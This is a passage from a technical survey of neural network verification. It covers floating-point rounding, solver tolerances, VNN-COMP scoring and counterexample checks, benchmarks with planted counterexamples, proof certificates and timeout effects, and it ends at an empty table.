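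A false proof also results if the solver declares a leaf empty when it contains a counterexample. An experiment in Gurobi's guide shows how a solver can miss a solution. It randomly changes the units of the variables in a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, which should leave the optimum unchanged. With factors of up to 10⁷, Gurobi still reports the original optimum, although with warnings about large violations. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stops almost at once and reports "Infeasible or unbounded model". In verification, C is bounded and so is f on C, so a verifier might rule out "unbounded" and wrongly conclude that the leaf is empty.

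Tightening the tolerance to reduce false alarms can make this error more likely. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, part of the manual for a modelling package that uses Gurobi, warns that the solver may falsely report a problem as infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too low.

| Error | Effect on the search | Possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The solver accepts a violated constraint or a fractional s | Minimum too low | False alarm |
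| The solver treats an empty leaf as non-empty | Extra leaf to settle | False alarm |
| The solver stops before reaching the optimum | Minimum too high | False proof |
| The solver declares a non-empty leaf empty | Counterexamples lost | False proof |

A verifier can guard against false proofs by computing the bound itself from the solver's multipliers. On a fully split leaf, any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound in the β-CROWN formula, and linear-programming solvers can supply multipliers along with their answers. The verifier can put these into the formula and round downwards. In the example with the optimality tolerance there are no split conditions, so the formula gives the minimum over the box, which is −0.0004. If the solver reports that a leaf is empty, the verifier discards it only if the multipliers give a bound of 0 or more. Errors in the multipliers can then leave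 a leaf undecided, but they cannot produce a false proof.

### Outward rounding

Bound propagation needs no solver, but rounding affects its bounds too. Wang, Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A computer that keeps only seven decimal places rounds both ends to 0. If the next layer multiplies the output by 1000, the correct range is 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the computed range is 0 to 0, which contains none of the correct values.

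ReluVal avoids this by outward rounding: it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the neuron's range becomes 0 to 0.0000001, and after multiplication it is 0 to 0.0001. This is wider than necessary, but it contains the correct range. (The example simplifies how floating-point numbers work. A 32-bit number can represent 0.00000001 accurately by itself, but adding it to 1 gives exactly 1.)

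Wang, Pei and colleagues apply outward rounding to every new interval and symbolic bound. They use 32-bit numbers, which they found precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks. They also report that some of Reluplex's counterexamples on these networks were false alarms caused by rounding.

PyRAT, one of the top three tools in the 2026 competition, also rounds outward when it runs on a CPU. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* explains that the GPU version does not, because it relies on the machine-learning library PyTorch, which does not let a program control the direction of rounding. Users who want numerically sound bounds therefore have to run PyRAT on a CPU and lose the speed of the GPU.

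Outward rounding keeps the bounds sound, but it breaks the convergence proof. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. After 23 halvings of this range, no 32-bit number remains between the two ends of a box. Suppose a verifier uses plain interval arithmetic on

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.0000001, with x between 1 and 2.

The convergence theorem guarantees a proof once the boxes are narrower than the margin, which is 0.0000001. But the smallest 32-bit boxes are about 0.00000012 wide, so their lower bounds remain negative. With 64-bit numbers, 24 halvings make the boxes narrow enough for a proof.

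In larger networks, rounding inside the layers usually limits the accuracy of the bound before the boxes become this small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 3,072 products, as in the first layer of a network for small colour images, can be off by about 0.018% of the sum of the products' absolute values. Outward rounding has to allow for such errors even when a box has shrunk to a point. The error in the bound is therefore at most L·w/N plus a rounding term that further splitting does not remove. A positive margin smaller than the rounding term may never be provable.

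### The network that runs

So far, f has been a function on real numbers, but the deployed network also computes in floating point, so its output can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating point, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ first and then adding 1 gives the correct value, 1.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed network's outputs, whatever order of operations and precision the computer uses. They prove that interval analysis can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve.

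The sum above shows why outward rounding is not enough. Let f = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5, which is 0.5 in real arithmetic. A verifier that subtracts 2⁵³ before adding the 1 makes no rounding error, so its interval for f is [0.5, 0.5]. This correctly proves that f ≥ 0 in real arithmetic, but a computer that adds the 1 first gets −0.5. If the verifier had also used that order, outward rounding would have given [−0.5, 1.5], which includes both results.

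The order in which the computer will perform arithmetic operations is often unknown during verification. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) notes that ONNX, a common file format for networks, does not fix this order. When Jia and Rinard compared five implementations of convolution available through PyTorch, the outputs usually differed starting at the first layer.

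A specification can be true of a real-valued function but false of its floating-point version. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. This happens because 1 + |x| is rounded up at the second input, which increases the denominator by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator.

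Rounding error usually has a small effect in trained networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions and assumes the network does too. On three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance. At the distances normally used with these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image. However, researchers have built networks on which verifiers give false proofs. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the tools that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own computation.

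Floating-point arithmetic makes completeness easier in one respect, because a deployed network has only finitely many possible inputs. If the order of operations is fixed, a program could in principle try them all and settle even ties. Manino and colleagues used exhaustive testing to find the correct answers for many of their single-input examples, but five 32-bit inputs already have up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives a better memory bound of polynomial space for floating-point formats with a fixed number of exponent bits, but not a practical algorithm.

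### Verifying the floating-point network

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 verification problems as C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which are designed to follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers returned correct verdicts on 11% of the problems, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

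| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |

The success rate fell quickly with problem size. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. It solved 3% of the problems on reinforcement learning networks from the neural network verification competition.

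A tool that uses a bit-precise method can still give wrong answers. ESBMC versions from 2022 and 2023 gave many false proofs on the same problems because of a programming error in one of the tool's algorithms, which nobody had noticed until an earlier version of the benchmark exposed it. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 problems.

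Mixed-integer programming can also verify floating-point networks if the encoding allows an interval of possible rounding errors around the real-valued results. Murray describes FMIPVerify as a sound verifier of this type. Its published tests use images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Encoding the network's rounding does not remove the solver's own tolerances, which a verifier has to control separately.

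Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to a much simpler test. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus that of another label, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for g, so that a change of size r in the input changes g by at most L·r. In real arithmetic, g stays positive within distance r of an image x if g(x) > L·r. The floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore bounds the gap between the real and floating-point values of g, by E₁ at x itself and by E₂ at every input within distance r. Writing ĝ for the floating-point value, any such input x′ satisfies

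ĝ(x′) ≥ g(x′) − E₂ ≥ g(x) − L·r − E₂ ≥ ĝ(x) − E₁ − L·r − E₂.

If the last expression is positive, the deployed network scores the predicted label higher than the other label everywhere in the region. Repeating the test for each of the other labels gives the certificate.

The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the most the weights can amplify it, then adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. The error bound for a sum of products holds for any order of addition, which addresses the problem with 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The bound does not cover every way of running a network, and Murray leaves fused operations and special hardware to future work.

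The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the method also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding error at x and tighten the bounds.

| Test set | Assuming real arithmetic | With worst-case rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
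| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because its inputs are large and the distance r is small. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while L·r grows with r, so on CIFAR-10 the allowance for rounding is slightly larger on average than L·r. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture. The method certified exactly as many inputs in 64-bit arithmetic as under the real-arithmetic assumption, but none in 16-bit arithmetic.

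Certification took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network. For CIFAR-10 this calculation took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours with exact fractions. Floating-point arithmetic with a proven error bound can therefore be a practical substitute for exact arithmetic. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that implements it is not verified.

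ERAN, an older verifier that uses linear bound propagation, can also account for rounding in floating-point networks, but doing so weakens its results more than those of Murray's method. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's share of images both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% in 32-bit arithmetic, even though Murray used a setting that undercounts the rounding. The share for Murray's method fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

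Murray's certificate does not split the input region, so a failed test is inconclusive. A branch-and-bound verifier could use the same kind of error bound. If the deployed network's output differs from f by at most E everywhere in C, then proving that f is at least E throughout C shows that the deployed output is never negative there. Convergence alone guarantees that the search will find this proof only if the margin is greater than E. If the margin is between −E and E, knowing its exact value may not be enough to determine whether the deployed network meets the specification.

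## How answers close to the boundary are checked

When the margin is close to 0, rounding can change a verifier's answer in either direction, and programming errors can make an answer wrong at any margin. Users therefore need a way to check an answer without trusting the program that gave it. A "violated" answer seems easy to check, because the verifier supplies an input that anyone can run through the network, but no number of test runs can confirm a "holds" answer.

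### Checking a counterexample

Running the network on a counterexample settles whether it is valid only if everyone agrees on how to run the network and how far a counterexample may miss and still count. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on both points for the 2026 competition. They check a submitted counterexample in three steps.

1. Compare the input with the original specification, with no tolerance. An input that lies outside C by 0.000001 fails.
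2. Ignore any output that the tool reports, and compute the output afresh in a fixed environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU.
3. Compare this output with the specification. If it violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. If it misses by at most 0.0001, it goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance".

A near miss earns full points but cannot refute another tool's "holds". For the specification f ≥ 0, the outcomes are:

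| Submitted input | Recomputed f | Class | Points | Refutes "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | −0.003 | Correct | 10 | Yes |
| In C | 0.00005 | Correct with tolerance | 10 | No |
| In C | 0.003 | Incorrect | −150 | No |
| Just outside C | −0.003 | Incorrect | −150 | No |

Earlier editions of the competition applied a fixed tolerance to the constraints, which changed the problem. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the true minimum of f is 0.00005. One tool correctly proves that f is never negative. Another returns the minimiser, and the organisers accept it because it violates the specification up to the tolerance. Two contradictory answers then both count as correct. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, settle disagreements in favour of the tool that reports a violation, provided its counterexample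 is valid. Read literally, this rule would even count the correct proof as wrong.

A tolerance on the input can cause a larger error, because the network may magnify it. Let f(x) = 0.001 − 100·max(0, x − 1), with x between 0 and 1. Then f equals 0.001 on the whole region, but a tolerance of 0.0001 allows x = 1.0001, where f is −0.009.

Under the 2026 rule, both tools in the first example still earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues accept this because rounding can make a genuine counterexample appear to fall just short. If the true value of f(x) is −0.00001 but ONNX Runtime computes 0.00002, the tool would lose 150 points under an exact test.

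Checking answers in a fixed environment makes verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation. ONNX Runtime rounds its calculations, while many verifiers reason about real numbers. Suppose a property requires a positive output and the true minimum is 0.00000001. If ONNX Runtime returns −0.00000001 at that point, the input counts as a fully correct counterexample, and a mathematically correct proof is rejected. If the signs are reversed, that point does not refute a false proof. The environment also varies slightly because each tool's developers choose the type of machine, and with it the CPU, so two tools that submit the same borderline input could in principle get different verdicts.

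In the SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino contributed, every counterexample lies exactly on the boundary. The benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the proof of NP-hardness does. A counterexample must make one output at least 1 and a second output at most 0. The second output is positive whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1, and because it is continuous, it can never be negative. It must therefore be exactly 0 at every counterexample. All 50 satisfiable formulas produce such ties, which the specification files count as violations. A verifier that checked only for strict violations would return "holds" on all of them.

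### What a wrong answer costs

With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, an answer that has probability p of being wrong brings an expected gain of

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which beats the 0 points for "unknown" only if p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A tool that is 95% sure of an answer therefore gains by giving it, even without a proof.

Tools have even less incentive to be careful when they answer "holds". The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they penalise a false "holds" only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. If "holds" is wrong with probability p, and a false "holds" is penalised with probability q, the expected gain from answering is 10 − 160pq. With q = 1/4, this is positive as long as p is below 1/4. Close to the boundary, q is likely to be small because counterexamples there can occupy a tiny part of C.

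Ladner and colleagues list these totals for the competition's regular track:

| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| Act | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The totals include "violated" answers without a counterexample, so the reader cannot tell from them how many specifications a tool falsely proved. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples produced invalid ones. This is consistent with the results, in which Agate got credit for 254 "holds" answers and no "violated" answers.

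A verifier can have few known errors even if its reasoning is unsound. SobolBox bases its "holds" answers on sampling and optimisation, yet it got credit for 204 of them and had only two results on the list of known errors. Five entrants are not on the list, including vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Their lack of known errors is encouraging, but it depends on how hard it was for other entrants to find counterexamples.

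### Planted counterexamples

The 2023 competition showed how comparison between tools can fail. No entrant found a counterexample for its vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, returned "holds" on every instance. Brix and colleagues explain that the α,β-CROWN team later helped show that these answers were unsound. Marabou had passed the problems to Gurobi, which could return "Infeasible" where counterexamples should exist. This is the false-proof error described in the previous section.

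In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to have counterexamples that they know but verifiers are unlikely to find. For each network, they choose ten random inputs, draw a box around each, and pick one point in each box for the network to misclassify. In every dimension, this point lies within 2% of the box's radius from a face, so it is close to a corner but usually not on it.

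Zhou and colleagues then train the network toward two conflicting goals. At the planted point, the wrong label should score higher than the right one, but by no more than about 0.01, because a larger margin makes the point easier to find. Elsewhere in the box, the network should resist gradient-based attacks. Training on new attacks kept undoing what the network had learned from old ones, so they train on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

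Zhou and colleagues then attack every instance much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and keep a planted point only if these attacks find no counterexample. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also include ten ordinary instances per network so that developers can't assume every specification is false. They measured the largest coordinate difference between each planted point and the nearest correctly classified input on two networks, and it averaged only 0.00026 and 0.00073.

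They gave the instances to four verifiers, with 100 seconds for each. Any "holds" answer on an instance with a planted counterexample is a false proof. The table shows how many false proofs each tool gave. Where there are two numbers, the first is for activation splitting and the second is for input splitting.

| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
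| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, one channel | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, three channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supported the transformers.

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image, and the library computed bounds as if each step were as long as the window. When it was not, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Comparing the two verifiers would have seemed to confirm the false proofs, because both relied on the same code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the interaction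 with Gurobi's quadratic solver.

On most of the other networks, the verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples and gave no false proofs, so they usually ended without an answer. A complete verifier would eventually find them all, but 100 seconds was rarely enough.

The competition now includes instances of this type. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that every SoundnessBench instance that year had a counterexample, so a "holds" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and only some have planted counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers as ground truth in future competitions. For now, a verifier that wrongly answers "holds" on a planted instance loses points only if another entrant finds a counterexample.

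### A proof as a tree with certificates

A separate program can confirm a particular "holds" answer by checking a proof of it. Planted counterexamples can expose a faulty verifier, but they cannot confirm an individual answer. With activation splitting, the proof consists of the tree of splits and a certificate for each leaf. The checker first confirms that every split has one branch for each state of a single ReLU, which ensures that the leaves cover C. It then uses the certificates to confirm that no leaf contains a counterexample.

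If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then by Farkas' lemma they can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added up to give an obvious contradiction. The certificate consists of those numbers.

Take the network from the section on activation splitting,

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.5.

The leaf where the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active requires x < 0 and x ≥ 0. The first condition is equivalent to −x > 0, and adding the second gives 0 > 0, which is false, so the leaf is empty. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 1 and 1. A checker only has to multiply the inequalities by these numbers, add them and confirm that the result is false.

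When a solver relaxes x < 0 to x ≤ 0, the leaf includes the point x = 0, but the certificate can still use the specification to rule out a counterexample. On this leaf f = 0.5 − x, so a counterexample would need 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. Without the constant 0.5, f = −x, which equals 0 at x = 0, and the same sum gives 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction. A proof format that allows only non-strict inequalities therefore cannot certify this case, even though f ≥ 0 holds.

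In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made Marabou the first neural network verifier to produce such proofs. Their worked example has inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first one's output and produces the network's output. Three leaves are enough to prove that this output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

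| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Contradiction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | not split | x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but is at least 1 | Multipliers for the network's equations |
| active | inactive | The output is 0, but must be at least 0.25 | The name of the variable |
| active | active | The second ReLU's input must be at least 0, but is at most −2 | Multipliers for the network's equations |

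The middle leaf needs no multipliers because two bounds on the same variable already contradict each other.

Real searches are harder to record because a verifier may tighten the bounds on its variables thousands of times. Storing a proof of each step would take too much memory, and many steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead keep two sets of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each set derives its bound directly from the constraints at the start of the leaf, however many intermediate steps the verifier took.

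Some steps depend on the shape of the ReLU and do not follow from linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records each such step as a lemma with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Proofs can be far longer than counterexamples because each of up to 2^N leaves may need a certificate. Isac and colleagues point out that if every true specification had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

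### What the first proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 ACAS Xu problems, of which Marabou answered "holds" on 113. The proofs had about 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected the certificates of 77. These leaves were spread over 16 problems, so 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full. They then passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a solver that uses sound arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right even though some of the multipliers were wrong.

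Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the problems. However, the experiments ran with several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, because the proof mechanism did not support them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) lists this loss of optimisations and the memory taken up by large proofs as two ways in which proofs slow a verifier down. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the proof does not cover that step.

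The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could then turn a sum of exactly 0 into a tiny negative number and create a false contradiction. A checker can avoid this by using exact arithmetic, since every finite floating-point number is a fraction and checking a certificate takes only addition and multiplication. Researchers have written such a checker in Imandra, a functional programming language in which they can also prove that the checker is sound. Exact arithmetic makes the checker slower, but the result no longer depends on the solver's tolerances.

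### Proofs from faster verifiers

Marabou's proofs depend on its simplex solver, while the fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a proof format that works for both kinds of verifier. The verifier records only the tree of splits, in a readable text file. The checker rebuilds the constraints for each leaf from the network and solves them again with Gurobi. If a leaf still contains unstable ReLUs, the checker solves a mixed-integer program. It tests a parent before its children, because if the parent has no counterexample, the children don't need to be checked.

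*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* presents a checker with about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. The tests used 400 true specifications for 16 image classifiers with up to 3,920 ReLUs, and allowed 1,000 seconds to solve each problem and check its proof. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 problems, and Marabou with its own checker completed 70. Much of this gap may come from the verifiers rather than the checkers, since NeuralSAT solves many problems that Marabou cannot.

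A fairer comparison uses the 54 problems that Marabou proved. The slowest check took Marabou's checker 785 seconds and the new one 38 seconds. The new checker certified 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs across two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

NeuralSAT's proof trees had 95 leaves on average, with about 600 unstable ReLUs in each leaf's problem, while those from α,β-CROWN had 230 leaves with about 410 unstable ReLUs each. Duong and colleagues suggest that verifiers could produce larger trees with easier leaves, which a checker can process in parallel. They also suggest using the fastest search while developing a network, then switching at the end to one that produces easily checked proofs.

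However, the new checker relies on Gurobi, and this matters most near the boundary. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker accepts a false proof. Marabou's certificates avoid this problem because a checker can confirm the contradiction without a solver. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes a correct solver, and propose using several solvers as a safeguard. Their method still helps catch errors elsewhere in a verifier. For instance, a checker that encoded average pooling correctly would have found a solution in at least one leaf of each false proof caused by the auto_LiRPA bug.

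Proof checking also covers only some networks and splitting methods. The method of Isac and colleagues handles piecewise-linear functions, and the checker of Duong and colleagues supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Neither could have certified an answer for the tanh network or the transformers on which Marabou failed. The newer proof format records activation splits but not input splits, so it does not cover proofs by input bisection, which verifiers often use on ACAS Xu.

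Other researchers are working on smaller proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes proving the specification for a simplified network and justifying the simplification separately. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to remove the many unnecessary lemmas that verifiers store during a search. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. In the competition, a tool can still answer "holds" without a proof, but Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

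## Time limits and unfinished searches

A verifier can prove a specification only if its search ends, and users seldom wait as long as the search may take. In most of their experiments, Bunel and colleagues allowed two hours per property on one processor core with 20 GB of memory. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN when searching for small parts of a network that reproduce the network's behaviour, and allows 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query.

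### A third answer

With a time limit, a complete algorithm can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It always stops, and it is still sound because it never reports an unfinished search as a proof. But it is no longer complete, because no single limit is long enough for every instance.

A verifier can return "unknown" for reasons other than running out of time. In the tests of software verifiers by Manino and colleagues, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came close to the time limit, but almost a third came within seconds, because many of the tools reject problems they cannot handle, regardless of how much time they have.

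Memory can also end a search. If a verifier stores a 32-bit lower bound and a 32-bit upper bound for each ReLU in every open subproblem, a network with 3,172 ReLUs needs about 25 kB per subproblem, so 20 GB holds roughly 790,000 of them. A full split tree exceeds that number at depth 20. Depth-first search needs far less memory, since it keeps at most one waiting subproblem per level, but it cannot always work on the subproblem with the lowest bound.

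A program that calls a verifier must also handle timeouts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) searches for the largest input change that a classifier tolerates, keeping a lower and an upper bound on it. A proof raises the lower bound and a counterexample reduces the upper one, but a timeout doesn't justify changing either. If time runs out, the gap between the bounds may be wider than the user asked for.

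A verifier can reuse work done before a timeout. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves subproblems from one search so that later, related queries can start from them. This usually saves time, but a very large number of saved subproblems can slow the next search.

### What a faster machine adds

Each extra level of a full split tree doubles the number of leaves. A verifier that bounds 1,000 subproblems per second bounds 100,000 in 100 seconds, enough for a full tree of depth 15. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster reaches depth 25, and one a million times faster reaches depth 35. If 300 ReLUs are unstable, the full tree can have depth 300.

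Xu and colleagues point out that using parallel hardware to bound n subproblems at once deepens the tree below a single leaf by only log₂ n levels. Their largest batch, 400 subproblems, adds between eight and nine levels.

But real search trees are uneven because good bounds close most branches early, so speed helps more than this calculation suggests. In an old comparison by Xu and colleagues, with a one-hour limit, the earlier verifier of Bunel and colleagues averaged 1,843 branches in 2,875 seconds on the hardest properties of the smallest network. Xu and colleagues' verifier averaged 96,755 in 634 seconds, about 240 times as many per second, which is equivalent to eight levels of a full tree. It reduced timeouts from 35.2% to 13.0%. On the deepest network, it reduced them from 54.0% to 1.6%, with only 1,439 branches on average. The older verifier solved linear programs and was often too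 slow to finish even these small trees.

Better bounds can therefore shorten a search more than faster hardware can. In a full binary tree, a bound that closes every branch ten levels earlier saves about as much time as a thousandfold increase in speed.

### Solved instances in the 2026 competition

In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, so a benchmark can have six instances of one hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Two benchmarks are nevertheless listed with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances and allows 116 seconds for each, although the original verification times ranged from seconds to days. The average limit across the regular track is about 141 seconds. These limits depend at least as much on the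 cost of running the evaluation as on the difficulty of the problems.

The regular track has 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (93.8%), vibecheck 3,108 (92.1%) and PyRAT 2,679 (79.4%). SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, solved 1,551 (46.0%).

The baseline, SuperSimple, came much closer to α,β-CROWN in finding counterexamples than in proving specifications. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but gave only 544 correct "holds" answers, compared with 1,982. Part of this gap is due to α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound, and part to its tighter bounds and its use of a GPU, which SuperSimple did not use.

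The shares also depend on how one counts, because a single benchmark, safeNLP, makes up almost a third of the track and more than half of SuperSimple's total. It consists of 1,080 small sentence-classification problems, each with a 20-second time limit.

| Way of counting | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,373 instances | 93.8% | 46.0% |
| Without safeNLP (2,293 instances) | 90.9% | 31.7% |
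| Average of the shares on the 24 benchmarks | 93.4% | 28.9% |

Tools also entered different benchmarks. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved 2,048 instances, or 60.7% of the track, but it entered only 11 benchmarks. It solved 85.0% of the instances in those 11, while α,β-CROWN solved 96.2% of them.

The share of instances a verifier proves also depends on which instances are chosen. For the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain bound propagation could verify, so SuperSimple unsurprisingly proved nothing there. A slightly harder question can also lower the share. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies that no change to a few pixels alters an image's label, mostly with a 30-minute limit. It verified 99.8% of the candidate instances for three pixels and 98.8% for four, but 87.8% overall when five and six pixels were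 included. Users can't infer from these percentages how often a verifier will finish on a new network.

α,β-CROWN solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks completely. Of the 209 instances it did not solve, 190 belong to five benchmarks, all of them made up of image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Instances | Not solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 |
| CORA | 180 | 28 |
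| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 23 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 22 |

"Solved" here means that a tool gave an answer and the organisers did not find it wrong. On the vision transformers, the entrant ACT answered "holds" on all 200 instances and received full credit, while no other tool proved more than 123. No entrant found a counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had filtered out images on which a strong attack succeeded, so the results do not show whether ACT was right on the instances that no other tool proved.

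### Robust accuracy as a range

Timeouts affect a tool's ranking and also how precisely it can measure a network's robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a verifier proves this for p out of n images, leaves u undecided and finds an error for the rest. If its answers are correct, the robust accuracy lies between p/n and (p + u)/n. The width of that range is the timeout rate, u/n.

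Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, measured six networks in this way. Certified training adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove it robust more easily. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, or 4.99%. Ladner and colleagues report the results for each network, and adding the timeouts to the proved share gives the last column:

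| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
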